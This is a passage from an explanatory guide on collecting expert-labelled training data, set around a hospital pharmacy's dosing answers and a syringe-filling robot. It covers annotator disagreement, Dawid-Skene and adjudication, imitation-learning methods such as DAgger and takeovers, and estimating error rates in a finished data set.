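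GPT-5's measured accuracy also depended on the choice of labels. Only 2% of the errors it flagged counted as real when judged by the annotators' unanimous verdicts, compared with 90% under the adjudicated labels. Some of the difference comes from the study's design, because the study used GPT-5's objections to help choose which sections the experts reviewed, and because the experts sometimes counted faults, such as bad citations, that the annotators' instructions left out. Even so, a developer who relied on the unanimous verdicts would have rejected a useful error detector.

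### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Disagreement also affects models trained on experts' judgements. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used judgements from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each labelled the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave four measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure, and the doses of two drugs. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383, which is "fair" on one common scale and "minimal" on another.

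The researchers trained a separate model on each of 11 consultants' labels, then ran the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Switzerland. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the worst pair agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The models agreed less about patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). A patient's assessment would therefore depend a good deal on which consultant's labels the model was trained on.

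Sylolypavan and colleagues then combined the consultants' labels, counting an A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive and an E as a prediction of death. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1. They also measured how "learnable" each consultant's labels were by training a model on some of the labels and testing it on the rest. These scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 reached an F1 of 0.438 and beat almost every single-consultant model.

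A second experiment used readings from the five hours before each patient's discharge or death. The selective vote again did clearly better with a strict rule for converting the scores into predictions, but only slightly better with a lenient one.

The study is better evidence that experts' disagreements pass into models than that selecting learnable labels is the right remedy. Sixty records are very few for five categories. One of the most learnable consultants gave an E to only 1.7% of them, so that consultant's model had a single example of a dying patient to learn from. The test also contained only patients for whom A or E counted as correct. A vote of 11 people tends to eliminate verdicts that few use, which may explain part of the full panel's poor score. Learnability measures consistency rather than accuracy, and the models trained on two of the most learnable consultants' labels agreed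 with each other at only 0.27.

The researchers also doubted that there is a "super expert" whose judgement should settle disagreements. They didn't know which consultants were senior, so they checked whether the models with the most learnable labels also did best in Switzerland. The correlation was 0.51 in the first experiment, and 0.64 and −0.51 in the two versions of the second. Learnability is therefore an unreliable guide to performance elsewhere, but these results provide little evidence about seniority.

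### Majority votes and weighted votes

A majority vote takes little effort and is accurate if the experts err independently, but it keeps any error that most of them share, as the earlier calculation with outdated guidelines showed. It also ignores differences in skill. Suppose check items have shown that one pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time. If the first calls a dose unsafe and the other two call it safe, a majority vote labels it safe.

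*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the standard rule for combining experts whose error rates are known. For each possible truth, multiply the probabilities of the verdicts that the experts gave:

- If the dose is unsafe, one expert is right and two are wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081.
- If the dose is safe, one expert is wrong and two are right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049.

If safe and unsafe doses are equally common, the probability that the dose is unsafe is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 0.62, so the better pharmacist's judgment slightly outweighs that of her two colleagues.

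The result is sensitive to how often each answer is correct and how many answers are possible. If only one dose in ten is unsafe, each product has to be multiplied by how often its answer is correct, and the probability drops to 0.16. If there are four doses, each equally likely to be correct, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, two people are unlikely to pick the same wrong dose by accident. Their shared answer is then right with probability 0.63, and the better pharmacist's with probability 0.35.

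### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Weighted votes require error rates, which the group may not have. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates and the right answers together. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), they devised it to combine doctors' diagnoses. The algorithm describes each expert by a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each verdict for each possible truth. A cautious pharmacist might call 20% of safe doses unsafe but only 2% of unsafe doses safe. *DAiSEE* (2016), a data set of video clips, lays out the procedure in four steps:

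1. Estimate the right answer to each item from the verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these estimates as true and calculate each expert's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the right answers, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 is the weighted vote from the previous example:

P(truth is k) ∝ πₖ × Πₙ φₙ(verdict of expert n | k)

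Here πₖ is how common answer k is, and φₙ comes from expert n's confusion matrix. The answers are probabilities, so in step 2 an item that is 70% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe item and 0.3 of a safe one.

In a simplified example, three pharmacists judge 1,000 doses, half of them unsafe, and each has a single accuracy figure. All three agree on 535 doses. Pharmacist A is outvoted on 85, B on 145 and C on 235. The algorithm changes its estimates as follows:

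| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, from majority vote | 91.5% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 36% |
| Final estimates | 95% | 80% | 70% | 67% |

The majority vote made A look worse than she was because it counted all 85 of her lone verdicts as errors. Once the algorithm accounted for how often B and C contradicted everyone else, it accepted A's verdicts on those doses.

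The calculation is reliable only if experts' errors are independent given the true answer. If B and C had learned from the same outdated table, they would make the same mistakes, and the algorithm would raise its estimates of their accuracy and lower its estimate of A's. It also ignores that some items are harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. *BayesPath* (2026) explains that the verdicts alone determine the error rates only up to a relabelling of the answers. In the pharmacists' case, the verdicts would fit just as well if the labels "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped and all three pharmacists were usually wrong.

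Items with trusted answers solve the last problem. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test collection of video clips, held the labels of a trusted subset fixed and used them to estimate each annotator's starting error rates. Its in-house experts had no such record, so the team credited them with the equivalent of 50 correct verdicts to make the algorithm treat them as reliable from the start. The hospital group's check items could serve as the trusted subset.

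Dawid-Skene requires several people to judge the same items, so it cannot be used on 2,000 answers each written by one person. With only two pharmacists, it cannot show which one is wrong when they disagree. It is most useful when many people have chosen from a short list of verdicts on many items and nobody has time to discuss them.

### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion can bring out evidence that would be lost in a vote. A doctor who has seen a tiny lesion, for example, can point it out to two colleagues who missed it and would have outvoted her. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured this effect for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs alone on a five-point scale, then discussed each disagreement until they all agreed.

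After discussion, the specialists identified 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Individually, they had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of them. Their majority vote had caught 88.1%, and the other 25 cases (11.9%) emerged only through discussion. The majority vote was least accurate on mild disease, where it labelled 58 of 125 cases as healthy. Discussion raised grades far more often than it lowered them.

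A retina specialist also examined 193 photographs on which the specialists' agreed grade differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts such as specks of dust on the lens. These are mistakes about what is in the picture, whereas some of the specialists' own disagreements came from vague boundaries between grades. The specialists resolved many of those disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions.

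These figures were calculated against the agreed grades, which no independent test confirmed. The same three specialists supplied the votes and the final grades, so the figures would not reveal a mistake they all made. But many of the corrections were based on visible lesions or recurring dust marks, so most were probably real improvements.

Discussion is expensive, and Krause and colleagues used it sparingly. Only 0.22% of the photographs used to develop their model had adjudicated grades, and they used those to choose settings rather than to train the model. The new model performed better than its predecessor, but it also had sharper images, more training data and a different design, so the study cannot show how much adjudication contributed. The hospital group could be similarly selective, adjudicating its whole test set, because a wrong answer there distorts every later measurement, but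 only the disputed or dangerous answers in its training set.

Having a senior arbiter settle disputes takes less work than discussion, since only one more person has to look at each dispute. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled every question on which two annotators differed. The haematologist saw the same records as the annotators, up to the same cutoff date, so hindsight could not influence the answer. The haematologist also classified each dispute between two answers as one that would change a patient's treatment, one that was trivial, or one in which both annotators were right but one gave more detail. The weakness of this method is that every difficult case depends on one person's habits.

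Adjudicators also disagree. When Cecil and Freedman gave 114 pairs of verdicts to medical experts, the experts agreed on 81%, but alpha was only 0.05, this time because "no error" was the rare verdict. In 12% of their judgements, the experts said they needed more research to decide. Each expert recorded an opinion before reading the earlier annotators' comments, because comments can help an adjudicator find an error but can also persuade her of one that doesn't exist. The hospital group should do the same, hide the authors' names, and send some settled disputes to a second adjudicator to see how often the result changes.

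### Keeping every answer

The group could also record that seven of ten pharmacists chose 250 mg and three chose 500 mg, and train the model to reproduce those proportions. Testers can then compare the model's distribution with the pharmacists'. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) mentions several measures for this, including the Manhattan distance, which is 0 when the distributions match perfectly. If the model gives 250 mg a probability of 0.9 and 500 mg a probability of 0.1, the distance is |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.4.

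Measuring expert agreement on an item requires many verdicts. If 30% of all pharmacists would dissent on a question, three pharmacists picked at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, and two will agree 58% of the time. Small panels can therefore make contested questions look settled. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that entropy, a common measure of how spread out the answers are, is also biased when each item has few labels.

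Imitating the proportions is a poor way for a model to choose a dose, since it would give 30% of patients 500 mg for no medical reason. The proportions are more useful for teaching a model which questions pharmacists disagree on, so that it could refer those questions to a person.

### Noise or information

Researchers differ on how to interpret disagreement between experts. The traditional view is that each item has one right answer and that disagreement is noise to remove. Critics reply that much of it reflects real ambiguity or legitimate differences. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites an influential finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. This would not happen if the disagreement came only from occasional mistakes.

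*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the most forceful recent case for keeping experts' disagreements. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists independently rated 360 AI-written answers to mental-health messages on eight qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters. For ratings of how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of AI, alpha was −0.203, which means that the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

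One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 on this quality. Of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4, she gave 163 a 2. In interviews, she said she gave high marks only if the AI explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts held incompatible but defensible views, that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds, and that adjudication would force someone to abandon a clinical philosophy.

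Their example could equally support the opposite view, because a sentence in the rubric stating whether an explicit reminder is necessary would probably have removed most of this disagreement. Deciding what that sentence should require would still be a choice about values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) makes the same point about AI safety rules, where clarifying an ambiguous phrase often means choosing between values. The psychiatric study was also small, and because its three psychiatrists each rated every answer only once, it could not measure how often they would have contradicted themselves.

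The best evidence for the view that disagreement is noise comes from experts who contradict themselves, because a person who changes her verdict on the same case isn't expressing a settled opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas also analyzed 29,511 cases from HealthBench in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI's answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

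If medical ambiguity caused these disagreements, they should be more common on questions to which medicine has no clear answer. A separate group of physicians had sorted many of the questions by type:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real ambiguity made no difference. This suggests the hospital group can prevent some disputes by including weight and kidney function in every question. Doing so won't prevent most disputes, because the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would achieve little.

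Whether to remove or keep disagreement depends on the question. If two pharmacists calculate different kidney function from the same formula and figures, at least one is wrong, and keeping both results would preserve an error. But pharmacists who differ on how strongly to warn a frightened patient about a rare side effect may both have good reasons. A data set usually contains both kinds of question, so the group has to sort its disputes by type before choosing a method.

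### Finding the cause of a disagreement

As in the pilot round, experts may disagree because of a slip or an unclear guideline. Oesterling and colleagues also identify differences in values as a cause, and they say these differences require a deliberate decision about whose views to include. They criticise majority voting for treating all these causes alike.

Repeated judgements help to separate the causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

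error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the expert + momentary slip

If each pharmacist judges an item only once, the group can't tell a slip from a stable opinion. A second judgement some weeks later separates the two, because a pharmacist will usually correct a slip but repeat an opinion. The group can therefore return the 45 disputed answers to both pharmacists, mixed with undisputed ones and without their earlier verdicts. It can then clarify the guideline and ask again about any remaining disputes.

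| Cause | Second judgement, same guideline | Judgement under a clearer guideline | Other signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One pharmacist changes her verdict | Not needed | Scattered over unrelated questions; more common late in a shift | Correct the answer; look at workload |
| Unclear guideline | Both repeat their verdicts | They agree | Concentrated in one type of question; pharmacists from one hospital side together | Keep the new rule; recheck earlier answers that it affects |
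| Real difference of opinion | Both repeat their verdicts | They still differ | Both accept the same facts and can cite support | Record both views, then decide openly which to teach |

A dispute can have more than one cause. For example, a pharmacist may repeat a mistake because she never learned the rule. Before calling a dispute a difference of opinion, someone should check both answers against the current dosing reference.

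Asking the pharmacists why they differ may not settle the disagreement, because people don't always know their own reasons. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model score business proposals as each of nine experts had. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of her background made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and the editing method may have handled long descriptions badly. Still, the result is a reason to compare the criteria experts give with the judgements they make.

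Oesterling and colleagues automate that comparison. They fit a simple, readable model to each annotator's past labels, based on which of 483 concepts appear in a text, and look for concepts that one annotator treats as unsafe and another does not. The models predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy. A cruder version could use the pharmacists' verdicts. If nearly all the cases that one pharmacist alone rejects concern overweight patients, she is probably using a different body weight in the kidney formula.

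Taking a vote on the few disputes that remain would only hide the disagreement. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes sending such cases to a larger panel that applies the same guidelines, and taking a majority vote only if that panel cannot agree. The hospital group's experts write answers instead of choosing labels, so the group has another option. The training answer can describe both accepted doses and when each is preferable, and the test can accept either one.

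## Demonstrating sequences of actions: drift, recovery and corrections

In a task with many steps, unlike a set of separate dosing questions, each action changes the situation that follows, so one mistake can lead to others. Roboticists call this compounding error. Suppose the hospital group also wants a robot arm that fills syringes from vials, and its pharmacy technicians demonstrate the task by teleoperation. In every recording, the needle meets the vial's rubber stopper at its centre. The trained robot will sometimes arrive 3 mm off centre, and no recording shows what to do from there. Its next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong, which may take it even further from what the technicians recorded.

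Skilled operators rarely get into the situations a robot needs to recover from, so flawless demonstrations can make a poor training set. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the operator backs up to an earlier position to try again.

Software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, have the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that an agent's input includes its own earlier reasoning and actions. Once an agent misreads a file, its input therefore contains an unfamiliar history, even if it has not yet changed anything.

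### How fast errors add up

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed how much compounding error can cost. Their result is part of the background to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's error rate per step in situations the expert reaches. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. At 1,000 steps, the same error rate gives a bound of 1,000, which is the highest possible cost.

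The worst case is when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means that the robot goes wrong immediately in 10% of runs. If it never recovers, it fails at all 100 steps in those runs, so the average across all runs is 10 failed steps. If the errors are spread evenly and the robot still never recovers, the average is about half as much, 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5.05.

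More clean demonstrations may not reduce a learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game by imitating a human player. The track floats in space, and training on extra laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the player's laps were all very similar. They also trained a learner to play a Super Mario game by imitating a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right next to obstacles, where the program had never been.

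### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the missing data by letting the learner make its mistakes. Their method, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action she would have taken.
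4. Developers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the robot carries out its own actions, not the expert's. When the needle arrives 3 mm off centre, the robot continues from there, and the technician later labels that position with "move 3 mm left". The next policy is then trained on an example of the correction.

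The corresponding bound is:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert immediately takes over. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the middle term is 0.1, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. The constant does not grow with T.

However, the two values of ε measure different things. In the DAgger bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the learners reach during training, which may be harder to learn than those the expert reaches. The improvement also depends on mistakes being reversible. A technician can correct a needle that is 3 mm off in a step or two, so u is small. But if one mistake, such as breaking a vial, ruins all the remaining steps, u is close to 100 and the improvement disappears.

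In the kart game, DAgger used one lap of data per round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. DAgger also improved a model that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. The model identified 83.6% of letters when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when DAgger trained it with its own, sometimes wrong, reading of that letter.

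Early policies can fill the data set with useless situations, such as Mario standing at the same wall for most of a game. Ross and colleagues got slightly better results by letting the expert choose some of the actions during data collection and halving that share each round. Mario then travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage instead of 2,980, out of roughly 4,200.

### Takeovers and injected noise

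Labelling thousands of situations after the fact is tedious, and a person may not be able to tell from a picture how hard to push. In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the robot and takes control when it starts to go wrong. The software records what she does until she hands control back. She sees the effect of each movement and can adjust the next one.

Developers of software agents often use a stronger language model as the expert. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) has small models work on real programming tasks with a 30-billion-parameter model as their teacher. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, the small model starts each task and the expert model takes over at a random turn. The expert's input doesn't indicate that another model took the earlier steps. This makes the data realistic, but if the expert treats those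 steps as correct, it may continue a mistake instead of correcting it. Tests that the finished program must pass would catch some of these cases.

A third approach produces small deviations while the expert is in control. Software adds a random disturbance to each command before the robot carries it out, and the expert's next command shows how to correct the deviation. The recording must contain the command she gave, without the disturbance. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, compared recordings with and without the disturbance on a simulated running robot. Recording the disturbed commands severely harmed performance when the noise was large, while recording the clean ones improved it.

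With enough noise, this method did about as well as DAgger on that robot, although it collects all its data in one session and never runs the learner. The experts in these tests were neural networks, which respond instantly and are not distracted by the noise. A technician might find it harder to steer a needle that keeps jumping, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

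### When clean demonstrations are enough

Foster and colleagues challenged the idea that long tasks are inherently harder to imitate. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that 10% of runs contain one mistake each, or that 0.1% of runs are wrong from start to finish. Foster and colleagues therefore measured the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. They showed that log loss, the −log p objective of supervised fine-tuning, keeps this share low. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound is:

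shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the highest total reward that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear, and doubling the number of runs roughly halves the bound. This holds under three conditions:

- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly.
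- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Otherwise |Π| grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range, such as 1 for a correctly filled syringe and 0 for anything else. If every step can earn a reward, R grows in proportion to T. The bound then does too, but it no longer grows with T².

Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better for every class of policies. But their comparison counts whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled situations instead, and finds that interaction needs fewer labels if the expert can recover easily from mistakes. In its method, the expert labels a single situation from each run. The hospital group could do the same when technicians' time is its main expense.

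In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. The learner had the same design as the neural network it imitated, so the first condition held automatically. That condition may fail with human experts, for example when a technician can see something the robot's camera does not show. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can again grow with length when the model cannot represent the expert, even with log loss.

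Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A language model can choose the same token as the expert, but a robot's joint angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, an error of 0.1 mm would become 1.4 metres after 100 steps. This is a worst case, and the simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that uses only clean demonstrations can avoid exponential growth on some tasks.

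Zhang and colleagues studied two remedies. One is noise injection, which works even in many unstable systems if the expert can recover from small disturbances and the physics is smooth. The other is action chunking, in which the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out before checking its sensors again. Checking less often can help in a stable system, where small deviations fade on their own, because a learned policy can react to them wrongly and enlarge them.

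Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast built-in controller moves the hand to the position the policy specifies. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Planning further ahead while still checking the sensors at every step did not have the same benefit. On the simulated running robot, which lacks such a controller, chunking was disastrous. The syringe robot could therefore use short chunks to move the arm, but chunking is a poor substitute for recorded recoveries if the vial can slip or tip over.

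### What can go wrong with corrections

The theory assumes that the expert's corrections are right, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), who trained robots partly on human takeovers, write in *π*0.6* that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. They also describe a takeover as a disruptive event.

Reaction time is one reason corrections can be paired with the wrong images. If a robot receives 50 commands a second and a technician takes 0.4 seconds to react, her correction responds to what the camera showed 20 steps earlier. If the arm is moving at 10 cm per second, software that pairs her action with the current image teaches the robot to make the correction 4 cm past the position she was reacting to.

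| Problem | Effect on the data | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay | Actions are paired with images that the operator had not yet reacted to | Responses to small test disturbances lag by a similar interval each time | Measure the delay and pair actions with earlier images; slow the robot down |
| Labels given out of context | The expert misjudges speed or force from a still image | Her labels differ from what she does at the controls | Show her a short video, or let her take over |
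| Late takeovers | The data show rescues from near-disaster but few early corrections | Many takeovers begin after the robot has already dropped or jammed something | Agree on an earlier signal for taking over, and practise it |
| Fatigue | The operator misses errors and corrects others carelessly | Takeovers become rarer during a shift, but failures do not | Shorten shifts; plant a few known faults to test attention |

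Fatigue may get worse as the robot improves. If a one-minute task goes wrong once in 20 runs, the operator has to intervene about three times an hour and has nothing to do in between. A falling number of takeovers can therefore mean either that the robot has improved or that the operator has stopped paying attention, and only the failure rate can distinguish the two.

A correction can also be precise in one respect and imprecise in another. A technician guiding a needle into a stopper must get its sideways position right but can approach from many heights. *BEE* (2026) accounts for this by training a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The robot's own learning then has to stay close to the human corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere. Each direction is weighted by the inverse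 of its variance, so one in which corrections vary by 1 mm counts 25 times as much as one in which they vary by 5 mm.

On three real-world tasks, *BEE* succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. It also needed the fewest human interventions.

### Robots trained on recoveries

Hu and colleagues separate two parts of a takeover that operators usually mix. In a recovery, the operator moves the robot back to a position covered by earlier demonstrations. In a correction, the operator completes the part of the task that was going wrong. When left to choose, operators mostly corrected and seldom recovered. Hu and colleagues therefore require every takeover to consist of a recovery followed by a correction, after which the run ends. They argue that if the run continued, later steps would start from situations that the robot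 would not have reached alone.

Recoveries are worth demonstrating even though they undo progress, because they let a robot try again after a failed attempt. Backing away from a vial takes less precision than piercing its stopper, so a robot can learn it from fewer examples. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%.

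The tasks included using two robot arms to hang a shirt on a hanger. Operators pressed a button to take over with virtual-reality controllers, while a coloured overlay on the camera view showed which positions were familiar to the robot. With 5 hours of data, the robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations.

The difference between 78.3% and 75.0% means little, because the margin of error with 60 trials is about 10 percentage points either way. The two systems also used different robots and models, so the data may not be the only reason for the saving in hours. In a fairer comparison, with full demonstrations that Hu and colleagues collected on their own robot, their method needed at most half as much data for the same performance. It also did better than ordinary takeovers, and policies that made more recoveries succeeded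 more often. In a simulated assembly task, ending each run after the takeover gave better results than letting it continue.

Amin and colleagues trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, using takeovers as well as the robots' own successes and failures. A second model estimated how close the robot was to finishing, and each action in the training data was labelled good or bad depending on whether it improved that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

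The method marked every human correction as good, regardless of the second model's estimate, so a careless correction counted as ground truth. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they doubt that experts do. They also note that takeovers fix large mistakes but do little for subtler qualities such as speed. Their main results do not separate the effect of the takeovers from the effect of the robot's own practice.

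### Feedback to the operator

Operators can also learn to give better demonstrations. In many projects, they hear only whether the task succeeded, and a reviewer finds jerky or hesitant recordings much later. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at Siemens that gives operators feedback on each recording right after it ends.

The software measures how often the robot comes near the limits of its movement, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands still. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) tracks progress through the steps of the task. Another language model turns the results into advice, such as gripping an object at its edge to leave room for the other hand.

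Narayanan and colleagues first tested the software on 100 recordings, 28 of which experts had judged to be failures. It caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged two successes. It missed some failures because one object hid another from the camera. The comments took about 20 seconds if the analysis began during the run and 43 seconds otherwise. An expert reviewer needed only 15 seconds, so the hospital group could instead have an experienced technician watch the first few dozen runs.

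Three novices then operated a humanoid robot, completing 30 runs of each task they attempted:

| Operator | Putting an object in a box | Passing an object between hands and dropping it in a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% success with feedback | 67% without feedback |
| 2 | Did not attempt | 53% without feedback |
| 3 | 80% with feedback | 87% with feedback |

Feedback appeared to help, but with only three people, differences in talent could explain the results. A run counted as a success if it contained no more than three errors, and the software's own error counts were among the main results. Operators may therefore have learned partly to lower those counts rather than to give better demonstrations. Narayanan and colleagues did not test whether robots trained on the improved recordings perform better. Still, feedback takes few resources and prevents some of the poor recordings that developers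 would otherwise have to find and drop.

### Choosing the mix

The right proportions of clean runs, recoveries and corrections depend on where the trained robot fails, so the hospital group cannot settle them in advance. It could proceed in rounds:

1. Record clean runs from varied starting positions until the trained robot completes the task some of the time.
2. Run the robot and note where each failed run first went wrong.
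3. Spend the next hours on takeovers at those points, with a recovery before each correction.
4. Retrain on all the data, test from a fixed set of starting positions, and repeat.

If 30 of 50 failures begin at the stopper and five begin when the robot picks up the vial, the stopper should get about six times as many takeovers. The technicians should not stage failures instead. Hu and colleagues warn that staged failures may not resemble the ones a trained robot gets into.

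The published proportion of clean runs varies. Hu and colleagues gave each round the same amount of operator time, so after several rounds clean runs made up a small minority of the operators' recordings. In their theory of noise injection, Zhang and colleagues use half clean and half disturbed runs. Training on disturbed runs alone leaves the robot inaccurate on the normal path, but in their experiments the exact split mattered little once there were enough disturbed runs.

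Some failures require a different kind of data. If the robot succeeds but works too slowly, more takeovers are unlikely to help, and the group should record faster clean runs or add reinforcement learning. If a needle touches the table, it is no longer sterile, and a technician who backs up and tries again teaches the robot to contaminate the medicine. The technician should instead demonstrate throwing the syringe away and starting again. If a mistake cannot be undone, the technicians should take over before it happens and show the robot how to stop.

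For a software agent that writes only text and commands, Foster and colleagues' result is a reason to try clean demonstrations first. The group should add corrections if the agent's failures cluster late in long tasks, after an earlier mistake.

Comparing two mixes of demonstrations takes more trials than most teams run. With 60 trials each and success rates around 75%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 percentage points. Testing both robots from the same starting positions reduces this variation somewhat. If the gap is small, the team can reasonably choose the mix that takes less of the technicians' time.

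## Auditing a finished set for wrong answers

A wrong dose among 2,000 written answers, unlike a vial dropped by a robot, can go unnoticed until a model has learned it. The hospital group therefore needs an audit, a second examination of the finished answers. It can check a random sample to estimate how many answers are wrong, or search for suspicious answers to fix as many errors as possible. It will probably need both, because a search finds more errors per hour but cannot measure the error rate by itself.

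### Estimating the error rate

Suppose the group draws 300 of the 2,000 answers at random and gives them to pharmacists who did not write them. Each auditor works out a dose before reading the recorded answer, because a fluent answer is easy to accept even when it is wrong. If the auditors find 12 wrong answers, the estimated error rate is 12/300, or 4.0%.

A different random sample might have contained 8 errors or 17, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval:

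(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole set therefore probably contains between 46 and 137 wrong answers. Checking four times as many answers would roughly halve the width of the interval.

Auditors also miss errors. To measure how many, the group can hide check items (extra answers with a known mistake) among the 300 answers. If the auditors catch 60% of these, the 12 real errors they found are probably about 60% of the real errors in the sample. The sample would then contain about 20 real errors, a rate of 6.7%.

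The 60% catch rate is itself an estimate. If it comes from catching 18 of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, which puts the corrected error rate between 5.3% and 9.5%. Chance variation in the sample of 300 widens that range further. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated catch rate will be too high and the corrected error rate too low.

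Auditors can also reject good answers. The correction then becomes:

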